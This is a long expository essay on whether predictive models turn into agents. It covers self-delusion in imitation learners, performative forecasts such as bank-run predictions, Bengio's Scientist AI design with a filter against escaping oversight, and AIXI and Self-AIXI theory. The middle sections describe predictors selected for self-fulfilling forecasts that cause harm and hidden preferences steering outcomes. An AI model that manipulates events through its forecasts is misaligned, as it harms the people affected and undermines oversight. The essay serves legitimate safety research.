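Real results may not correct the predictor soon enough, as Ortega and colleagues show with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The predictor learns from records of the expert's games, which do not show which arm was best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and the best arm is a third as likely to lose. So when the predictor pulls an arm and loses, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best by 6 × ⅓, or 2, which raises the probability from 20%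 to 33%. Only the loss is evidence, so the probability should fall to 8%.

This predictor settled on a wrong arm in two of three simulated games of 20 pulls. In three more games, a version that learned only from the payouts, not from its own choices, ended on the best arm every time. This corrected version samples a guess about the best arm from its current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true. Under broad conditions, it converges to the expert's policy. But this expert averages 0.55 per pull, while a utility maximiser would average 0.75, so removing self-delusion only raises the predictor to the expert's level.

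### A guess that becomes a fact

In a language model, sampled words take the place of trades. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is answering a question about a research paper, cannot identify the paper's author, and happens to sample the name Maxwell. The text now says that Maxwell is the author, and people who write such sentences usually know who the author is. If five authors are equally likely and people name the right one 95% of the time, the model's probability for Maxwell jumps from 20% to 95% after it samples the name, although its guess is right only 20% of the time. Its later sentences then build on the error.

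A perfect predictor's samples have exactly the same distribution as human writing, so nothing is wrong with the answer as text. But human writing is connected to the facts through its author's knowledge, and the samples lack that connection.

This makes fiction a safe case. Ortega and colleagues point out that an action can correctly be treated as evidence if it comes first and determines the hidden fact. Once a story gives the captain a brother, the captain has one, and the model should continue accordingly. A simulated character can therefore have consistent beliefs about its own story while the same network makes errors about the world outside it.

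Self-delusion also disappears if the experts used no hidden information in choosing the recorded actions, or if the predictor's observations reveal that information. A chess imitator that receives the whole board has everything the players knew about the position. For cases in between, Douglas and colleagues measure the problem by KL(p(a | s)‖p(a)), where s is the hidden state and a is the expert's action. Its average over s is the mutual information between s and a, which is zero exactly when the expert's actions reveal nothing about s. This average is log 2, or 0.69, for the stock trader. For a trader who is right only 75% of the time, it is 0.13, and the predictor then predicts that 75% of its own trades will make a profit, when 50% do.

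With success conditioning, the predictor's shortfall shrank as the people in the data became more skilled. But here, if their skill comes from information the predictor lacks, more skill leads to more self-delusion in the predictor. The theory of agents should therefore fit a predictor best when the people in its data were skilled and had no information the predictor lacks.

### Training that removes the error

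Ortega and colleagues propose separate training signals for what a network observes and what it does. For observations, the network predicts what comes next and is scored by the usual log loss. For actions, it predicts the choice of an expert who knows the hidden fact and follows the game, then samples and takes its own action. The expert then reveals what the right action would have been, and the network's prediction is scored by log loss against that action. The network's own actions carry no information about the hidden fact during this training, so treating them as evidence raises its loss. With enough training, its predictions approach the correct probabilities, which treat each of its past actions as an intervention, written "do".

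This remedy requires an expert to be present throughout. If the network learns only from records, it may choose an action that the expert did not take, and the record then doesn't show what would have followed. Another record that starts with the chosen action can't fill the gap, because a different hidden fact may lie behind it. Even a collection of every possible game would have this flaw. Pretraining uses only records, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from records alone an open problem.

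Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the predictor on its own actions and their real results. Retrained on its own trades, half of which lost money, the stock predictor would learn to forecast a profit with probability one half. They tested the method on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the other five varied. A small network was first trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open once the last switches had moved.

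The researchers scored self-delusion as the KL divergence between the network's forecasts of the lock opening and the true probabilities. Retraining on the network's own games, with its failures marked as failures, reduced the score from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the information that the experts had.

### Evidence from language models

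Recent experiments on language models bear indirectly on self-delusion. To avoid it, a network must at least distinguish its own words from other people's, because the same word supports different inferences depending on who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of this ability in post-trained models and almost none in base models. They gave the post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answers to 20 prompts, some written by Llama itself and some by four other models. They measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is low when a model is confident, and found that it was lowest on Llama's own answers. The other four models also had the lowest entropy on their own answers, so the cause cannot simply be that one model writes more predictable prose.

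The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 (in natural logarithms) at 70 billion. The OLMo 3 family has saved versions from each stage of training. In those models, the effect appeared after the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, but only for text in the assistant's role. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. G. and Lindsey were surprised that fixed examples were enough to produce the effect. A model can apparently learn to recognise its own text without the retraining on its own output that Douglas and colleagues recommend.

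Recognition is only part of the remedy, though. A model that gave its own guesses no weight as evidence would be no more confident about Maxwell after writing the name. Higher confidence on its own text might mean that the model has kept track of what it planned to write, or that it treats its guesses as facts, and next-token entropy cannot distinguish the two. A direct test would have a model guess a fact it cannot know, then compare its later confidence in that guess with its confidence when a reliable source states the same thing. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts, not long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with documents and tool output, where self-delusion could do the most damage.

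*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to showing that a model treats text as evidence. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence. When the sentence said that the model's second-choice action was correct, the model's preference shifted towards that action. Comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the shift was mainly due to the content. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning. The added sentence reported no new observation, so an assertion in the model's own reasoning was enough to change its choice. But the researchers had written that sentence, and a model might respond differently to a guess it had sampled itself.

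### Forecasts that cause what they describe

Suppose depositors read a forecast of a run on their bank. If the forecast is above one half, they panic and a run happens with probability 0.9. Otherwise the probability is 0.1. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate, and both have an expected log loss of 0.33, so log loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

Now suppose that panic causes a run with probability 0.99. The accurate forecasts are 0.1, which still has a loss of 0.33, and 0.99, which has a loss of only 0.06 because an almost certain run is easier to predict. If developers score forecasts against what happens after publication and keep the version of the predictor with the lowest loss, they will select one that causes bank runs, even though nobody gave it a goal about banks. Pretraining gives a model no such incentive, as janus argued, but training on the outcomes of published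 forecasts does. The negative of the log loss then works as a utility function over events in the world, and the theory of agents applies to the predictor itself.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For example, suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.3 plus half the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, because it makes the probability 0.6. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 0.82, which raises the probability to 0.71. The forecaster gains more by making the run easier to predict than it loses by overstating the risk.

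Better scoring rules help in some cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to an accurate one. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise finds that standard rules can reward manipulation, and constructs rules that discourage it in a model that allows audits. Both positive results concern yes-or-no questions, but a language model predicts among thousands of tokens.

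### Reflective prediction

porby, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, calls a forecast reflective if it concerns something that the forecast itself may influence, including the predictor's own later outputs. Ordinary data leave little freedom in a forecast. A reflective forecast may have several values that fit everything the predictor has learned, and a hidden preference could then choose among them at no cost in accuracy. The ideal predictor described earlier, whose utility function covers only its outputs given its inputs, would have no such preference. On porby's account, it would spread its probability over everything that its inputs allow, and would not pick an option because it served some goal.

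This requirement is hard to state exactly. Choosing the forecast with the highest entropy is not enough, because a predictor that accounts for its own influence can still settle on one self-fulfilling outcome. porby suggests that the predictor should forecast as if the forecast's publisher were an unknown predictor drawn from all possible ones. Any remaining bias towards one outcome would then be common to all predictors rather than specific to a single network.

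In the original bank example, if half the possible predictors would announce 0.1 and half 0.9, the forecast would be 0.5. But publishing 0.5 does not cause a panic, so the probability of a run is 0.1. The forecast favours neither outcome beforehand, but it is inaccurate, with an expected loss of 0.69 instead of 0.33.

porby leaves the problem unsolved. Many possible predictors might independently reach the same strategy, in which case averaging over them would still favour some outcome, so porby recommends finding another way to constrain reflective forecasts. Pressure towards consistency may also be weaker here than elsewhere, because a goal that affects only reflective forecasts conflicts with little else that the network has learned.

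### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to design training that cannot reward a forecast for its effects. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, answers questions with probabilities. Each record in its data is labeled as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as an act of communication, such as a named society's claim that the Earth is flat. The predictor has to explain why the society made the claim, but can still give the claim itself a very low probability. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, presents this approach in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as an answer to systems that become goal-directed, unnoticed, while learning to imitate people.

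The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior on a fixed dataset. The objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing the predictor's answers. The predictor may still forecast those effects if asked. Developers may add later results to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

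The formal version of this rule is a symmetry condition. Training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike, for any rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a walker on a line, who steps right with whatever probability the predictor announces, provided it lies between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor could steer the walker by choosing its forecasts. A predictor that is symmetric between left and right cannot steer the walker to position 5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It can still steer the walker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has the required symmetry, but a partly trained network may lack it.

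When several forecasts would be accurate if published, an ordinary program chooses between them. For each number q, the predictor estimates how likely the event would be if the program published q, and the program looks for values of q that equal the estimate. In the bank example it would find 0.1 and 0.9, and could publish 0.1 under an explicit rule that favours less harm. There may also be no value of q that equals the estimate. If a forecast above one half led the authorities to act against the run, so that the probability of a run was 0.1 after a high forecast and 0.9 after a low one, every forecast would be wrong. The program could then publish the least inaccurate number or publish nothing.

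### The bound and its assumptions

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To bound that risk, Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and add a filter. The filter withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, taken together, raise the log-odds of harm above a chosen limit despite the filter. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

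probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

C and R are defined by grouping all predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies any band's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

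The proof is a few lines long, so the safety case depends on the claim that C × R is small, and neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot has to get 100 harmful turns past the filter with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

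They note that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the illustration gives little reason to expect a tiny R. A network that misjudges how flattery affects vulnerable people might make all 10,000 errors because of that one fault. If one network in a thousand had it, the share would be about 0.001.

For C, they argue that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors and could favour them only through accidental correlations. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it. Experiments could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but could not establish on their own that R is small. Sampling untrained networks would reveal little about the bands that matter most, because these networks almost never have a loss as low as that of trained ones.

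The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the outcome, and that the ideal posterior is itself safe when filtered. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result that does not need a bound on C. If the network approaches the ideal posterior as computation grows, the filtered system approaches the ideal posterior's level of safety. They give requirements for labelling the data but no finished algorithm, and they have not tested the design on a trained system.

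### Agents built around the predictor

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. A program can use the predictor to forecast the results of several actions and then carry out the one with the best forecast. The theorem does not establish that such a program is safe, and it no longer applies if developers train the predictor on the results of those actions.

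According to Wiblin's introduction to a 2026 interview, Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that in practice the approach would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. porby's *FAQ What the heck is goal agnosticism* warns that people could misuse a powerful system that has no goals of its own, and rates this danger above that of nuclear weapons.

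The objection about alignment seems right for the surrounding program, whose goals come from its programmer. Even the rule of publishing 0.1 to avoid a bank run makes that program a small utility maximiser.

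## Mathematical results on universal predictors and universal agents

If we ignore limits on computation, we can define an ideal predictor and an ideal agent exactly, and whether one follows from the other becomes a mathematical question. Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in the 1960s. Marcus Hutter later added a search for the actions with the highest expected reward and called the resulting agent AIXI. No computer can run either Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI.

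### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor averages the forecasts of every computable explanation of the data, giving shorter explanations more weight. An explanation ν is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest version of that program. The predictor gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's starting weight. As data arrive, Bayes's rule moves weight towards the explanations that predicted them well.

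Suppose the data really come from one of these explanations, μ. The sum contains μ's term, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knows the true source by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. If the shortest description of the source takes 10,000 bits, the excess averages at most 0.01 bits per symbol over a million symbols, and at most 0.00001 over a billion. The source may change over time, and it may include people or machines that are learning.

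### AIXI

An agent sends the world an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, replaces the unknown probabilities in standard decision theory with Solomonoff's mixture. After a history h, AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

Q\*(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ max_a′ Q\*(hae, a′)].

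The parts of the formula have different origins:

- ξ(e | h, a) is prediction. It is Solomonoff's mixture, adapted so that each explanation receives the actions as inputs and predicts only the percepts.
- Σ_e averages over the possible percepts, which turns the prediction into an expected value.
- The special role of r is an addition. The predictor forecasts rewards along with everything else, but would serve equally well in an agent that tried to avoid them.
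- γ is an addition too. It is a discount factor below 1, and at 0.9 each step of delay lowers the weight of a reward by 10%.
- max_a′ adds the search. The value of an action depends on the best next action, whose value depends on the best one after that, and so on. With two actions and two percepts, looking ten steps ahead means comparing about a million futures.
- Taking the action with the highest value is the last addition.

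AIXI has the beliefs, utility and rule of choice that the theory of agents describes, with one particular prior. It avoids self-delusion because its actions enter as inputs, so it does not treat them as evidence.

Hutter also constructs a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l, which is impractical for programs of any useful length.

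### Why the loss bound does not carry over to action

Hutter states that systems that act cannot be reduced to induction systems, because the loss bounds for passive prediction fail once actions matter. In an invented example, a corridor has 1,000 doors, and each locks permanently behind anyone who enters. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the others lead to no reward. A predictor that watches other people open doors loses at most log₂ 1000 bits in total, or about 10, compared with someone who knows the right door. An agent with the same beliefs has to pick a door, and 999 times out of 1,000 it loses all future reward. Doubling the number of doors adds one bit to the predictor's maximum loss and halves the agent's chance of picking the right door.

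Once inside an empty room, the agent correctly forecasts no reward forever, so its predictions of what will happen are not at fault. Such predictions are enough for an onlooker, but to choose well, the agent also needs good forecasts of what would have happened after actions it did not take. AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth along the path it follows, but they are not guaranteed to do so along other paths.

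AIXI has weaker guarantees. By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Hutter also proved that if some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment of a given class, AIXI will also learn to do so. No policy can do this in the corridor, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

Hutter's argument therefore rules out deriving an agent's success from a predictor's accuracy alone. It leaves open whether prediction could replace the search.

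### Replacing the search with self-prediction

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI that forecasts its own future actions and does not search for the best ones. It has a second mixture ζ, this time over policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h).

The weight ω(π | h) is the probability that π is the policy the agent is following, given what it has done so far. The value of an action becomes

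Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ Σ_a′ ζ(a′ | hae) Q(hae, a′)],

and Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. The only change to the formula is that an average over predicted actions has replaced the maximum over later actions. One maximum remains, at the current step.

Self-AIXI could make up for the lost search by gradually improving on its own predicted behaviour. The best next action is at least as good as the average of the actions its self-model predicts. When Self-AIXI takes that action, it becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns to expect slightly better behaviour. The next choice then improves on that higher forecast. The training of AlphaZero and its successor MuZero uses a similar process in practice. Catt and colleagues also built computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI. The Self-AIXI version did better in three of five test environments and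 equally well in the other two.

Catt and colleagues claimed that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's. Their proof first assumes that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The self-model then learns to forecast the agent's actions accurately, so choosing the best next action soon gains less than some small amount β over the forecast. The proof then bounds the agent's shortfall from the optimum by

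β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

The number α comes from another assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". The agent's expected shortfall after the most damaging alternative action may be at most 1 + α times its expected shortfall after the action it takes, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. This allows the shortfall to be about 11% larger at γ = 0.9, but only about 1% larger at γ = 0.99. The assumption becomes stricter as the agent gives more weight to future rewards, which is when a search would be most useful. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds except in exotic cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) relies on the convergence result to connect Self-AIXI with active inference.

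### The gaps in the proof

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, identifies problems with both assumptions. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, a gap that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Wyeth also argues that the condition on alternative actions essentially assumes the conclusion.

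Wyeth illustrates this with a swimmer who wants to reach another island. The best plan is to jump in and swim, which the swimmer can do. But a swimmer who is unsure of its own later choices may fear that it will jump in and then let itself sink, so it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

The card game from earlier shows that the fear can last forever, even in an agent that is almost certain of its own policy. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the agent knows these rules, and its self-model contains two policies. The agent's actual policy, which opens with a heart but would follow an opening diamond with two more diamonds, has a weight of 99%. A policy of choosing at random has the other 1%.

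To value an opening diamond, the agent must predict what it would do after playing one. Its actual policy never opens with a diamond, so Bayes's rule shifts all the weight to the hypothesis that it plays at random, and a random player wins a quarter of the time after a diamond. A heart wins half the time, so the agent plays a heart. This confirms its self-model, and it keeps winning half its games, whereas AIXI would win them all.

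Here the policy class does contain the agent's policy, so that assumption holds, but the other one fails. The agent predicts that it would fall three quarters short of the best result after a diamond and achieve the best result after a heart, and no permitted value of α covers that difference. The error combines predictor-policy incoherence with a kind of self-delusion, in which the agent treats its own move as evidence about itself.

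Wyeth tried to replace the disputed condition with a clearer one by proving that an agent is close to optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the best next action. According to a later edit to the essay, the proof is broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and Wyeth doubts the theorem is true as stated. The example of the card player, with its 99% confidence, supports that doubt.

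Full planning also has a drawback. In another of Wyeth's examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, planning to behave properly each time. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out, because it has the same doubt about its future actions that keeps the swimmer on the shore.

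### Reflective oracles

An agent whose self-model must contain its own policy faces a problem of self-reference. Self-AIXI's choices depend on a mixture over all policies in the class, and a policy that depends on the whole class may be too complex to belong to it. For example, no computable class of this universal kind contains AIXI. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because a Bayesian learner's beliefs must give the truth some positive probability.

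A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query about the behavior of programs, including those that query the same oracle. A query tests whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold exactly. This prevents a contradiction when a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so its probability equals the threshold and the random answer is allowed.

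In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use such oracles to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and Self-AIXI's own policy. This fills the first gap in the proof. They do not address the condition on alternative actions, and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

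Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to their answers, although it cannot determine how close any approximation is. The construction therefore shows that an agent can have consistent beliefs about itself, but does not give a practical way to compute them.

### The repair with random exploration

Kim and Lee (2026) removed the remaining assumption in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, but with a small probability τ picks an action at random. They prove that its shortfall from the optimum eventually stays below any chosen tolerance if τ is small enough, provided that its self-model includes its actual policy and its world-model includes the actual environment. Reflective oracles can ensure that the models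 meet this condition.

In the card game, exploration makes the agent sometimes open with a diamond, so a diamond no longer proves that the player is random. As the self-model's correct forecasts accumulate, it comes to predict good play after a diamond too, and the agent switches to opening with one. The agent eventually wins 88% of its games at τ = 0.1 and 98.8% at τ = 0.01. The remaining losses come from exploration.

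The theorem guarantees little about how fast the agent learns. Its proof relies on an exploring agent having some chance of trying any sequence of actions, so a self-model that is accurate on average must also be fairly accurate about rare sequences. To cover rare sequences, the proof multiplies the prediction error by (number of actions/τ) once for every step the agent looks ahead. For a tolerance of 0.05, two actions and γ = 0.9, Kim and Lee's explicit conditions, which they state for a closely related agent, put τ at 0.0005 or less and the number of steps at 44. The error could then grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸. A real agent might learn much faster than this worst case.

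"Optimal" is also a weak standard here, because the theorem compares the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current situation. Someone locked in an empty room in the corridor counts as optimal, since no policy would do better from there. And if a fatal action is always available, an agent that explores at a constant rate will eventually take it. Catt and colleagues cite a related result, that agents meeting certain strong standards of eventual optimality also die with certainty. Exploration thus makes the theorem hold, but it exposes the agent to the risk that the swimmer was avoiding.

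Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, goes further in replacing planning with prediction, because it has no explicit model of the world or of itself. For each possible action, it predicts the total reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps. It then takes the action with the highest predicted total, apart from occasional exploration. They prove the same kind of near-optimality for AIQI.

AIQI loses this guarantee when it learns from someone else's behaviour. AIXI can sometimes learn optimal play by watching a poor player, because it learns how the environment responds to actions and does its own planning. AIQI instead learns how much reward usually follows each action when the poor player makes the later choices. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments this keeps AIQI from becoming optimal, even though another policy could learn to be optimal from the same history. Predictor-policy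 incoherence can therefore occur even in a predictor with unlimited computation.

### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI and Self-AIXI are both separate from their environment and exchange messages with it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this separation as an idealisation. A real agent is part of the world, cannot hold a complete model of something larger than itself, and has to reason about itself as one of the objects in that world.

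The obvious remedy is to run Solomonoff's predictor on the whole sequence of actions and percepts, much as a language model predicts a transcript that contains both its own words and other people's. But AIXI-like choices are not computable, so they may lie outside the predictor's hypothesis class. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports work with Hutter showing that the predictor can fail to learn after certain sequences of actions, though nobody knows whether the agent would choose those sequences. The problem disappears with a reflective oracle. Wyeth also argues that, with the oracle, one joint predictor and two separate ones assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor.

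Meulemans and colleagues develop this approach into a theory of embedded agents. Each agent has a single mixture over "universes", which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as it would on any other event, so its own choice can be evidence about similar agents.

Two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so it cooperates when q exceeds 5/7. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect whatever q is, because its choice does not cause its copy's choice.

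So prediction leads to evidential decision theory, a version of the theory of agents in which the best action is the one that would be the best news. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because current models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. It has the same drawback as the reasoning of the stock trader and the card player. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its mixture contains the true universe, but the card player also predicted correctly along its own path and still misjudged the card it never played.

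### What prediction leaves out

| Agent | What it predicts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | The next symbol | Nothing |
| AIXI | Percepts, given its actions | Reward, choice of the best action, search over all later actions |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Reward, choice of the best next action |
| Repaired Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Reward, choice of the best next action, exploration |
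| AIQI | Its total reward after each action | Reward, choice of the best next action, exploration |

These results remove the most expensive part of AIXI, the search over later actions, and leave a short rule for the current step. The rule can't be dropped, though. If Self-AIXI sampled its action from its self-model, its expected reward would equal the self-model's forecast, and it would never improve. The gain at each step is

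max_a Q(h, a) − Σ_a ζ(a | h) Q(h, a),

which comes entirely from choosing the maximum. Success conditioning depended on selection in the same way.

The reward also has to come from outside, as the utility did in the earlier derivations. The repaired agent explores at random because the proof depends on it, and this departs from both theories. An ideal predictor has no use for data beyond what it receives, and an ideal agent would explore only when it expected the information to be worth the reward it would give up.

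The reduction therefore works better than one might expect from Hutter's statement. Adding a reward, a one-step choice and some exploration to universal prediction produces near-optimal behaviour within a stated error, but each addition is part of what makes the system an agent.

### What the ideals show about trained networks

The negative results carry over to networks most easily. In the thousand doors and card player examples, agents fail despite perfect prediction along their own path and unlimited computation, so neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network can solve the problem in general. A particular network may still avoid the error, for instance by generalising from other card games, but not because of its low log loss.

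The positive results need much more support. Catt and colleagues suggest that language models could serve as the predictors in a practical Self-AIXI, but warn that the guarantees disappear if the self-model is a black box instead of a Bayesian mixture. Universal agents also learn perfectly from every step and never forget, and the theory ignores the difficulty networks have in doing this. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers typically do not use the pretrained model to forecast the future during post-training, so the convergence theorems do not describe how assistants are trained.

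Limited computation is a still larger obstacle. Wyeth once hoped that the theory of AIXI could be extended to agents with bounded computing power, but no longer believes this can be done directly. An agent with unlimited computation does not need a calculator or notes, but a language model often gets an answer right only because it has written out the intermediate steps. A theory that assumes unlimited computation cannot predict when the model will need those steps.

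## Proofs that capable agents contain predictive models

AIXI contains a predictor by design. Several theorems since 2024 show that an agent that succeeds in enough different situations must contain a predictive model of its surroundings, even if nobody built one in.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently just by responding to what it senses. People who disagreed often cited the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly proves that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that there is a best controller that responds to each state in one fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state can meet that description.

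### Finding where an agent switches

Levine uses a thermostat to show why success in varied conditions requires a model. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater makes a cold room colder. A device that kept working after every such rewiring would have to keep track of what is connected to what.

Richens and Everitt turned this idea into a theorem about an agent that makes a single decision. Researchers intervene on the environment, for instance by forcing a variable to take some value, and tell the agent what they have done. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest achievable in the changed environment. If its regret is at most δ under a broad class of interventions, researchers who know its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions alone. This model gives the probability of each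 variable's values given the variables that directly affect it, so it also predicts the results of interventions. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and with zero regret the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are those where effects happen to cancel out.

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent choosing between two treatments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drug A cures every infection that is not resistant, drug B cures only resistant ones, and a cure has a utility of 1. The agent prescribes for simulated patients it cannot examine. The researchers want to find r, the probability that a patient who has taken antibiotics before has a resistant infection.

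They give the agent a series of cases. In each, there is a probability α that the patient has had antibiotics and the infection has developed naturally, and a probability 1 − α that the researchers have swapped in a non-resistant strain. The agent knows α. Drug B cures the patient with probability αr and drug A with probability 1 − αr, so a utility maximiser switches from A to B when αr reaches ½. If the agent switches at α = 0.625, then

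r = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The same method gives the rest of the model. For patients whom the researchers have kept off antibiotics, they swap in a resistant strain instead, and the agent switches drugs when α(1 − r) = ½. If it switches at α = 0.556, r is 0.1 for these patients. For patients whose history the researchers have left alone, a switch at α = 0.725 gives r = 0.31. If x is the share of patients who have taken antibiotics, then 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.31, so x = 0.3. The researchers can therefore infer from the agent's choices between two drugs alone that 30% of patients have taken antibiotics and that antibiotics raise the chance of resistance from 10% to 80%.

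This is causal knowledge, because the researchers decided who took antibiotics. If antibiotics and resistance were correlated only because both are common in hospitals, r would have been the same for patients who were given antibiotics and patients who were not.

An agent with some regret can switch a little early or late. If its cure rate is always within 0.05 of the best possible, it may switch anywhere between αr = 0.475 and αr = 0.525, so the researchers' estimate of r could fall anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the regret roughly doubles this range. A weak effect, such as one that raises resistance from 10% to 12%, could go unnoticed.

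The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and with all mixtures of these interventions. Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had some other treatment and must make good decisions there without trial and error. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment. In the example, this means that prescribing a drug does not breed resistance, although it does in real hospitals. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that others can remove it.

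### Chains of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can chain up to n sub-goals and can offer alternatives. The paper assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

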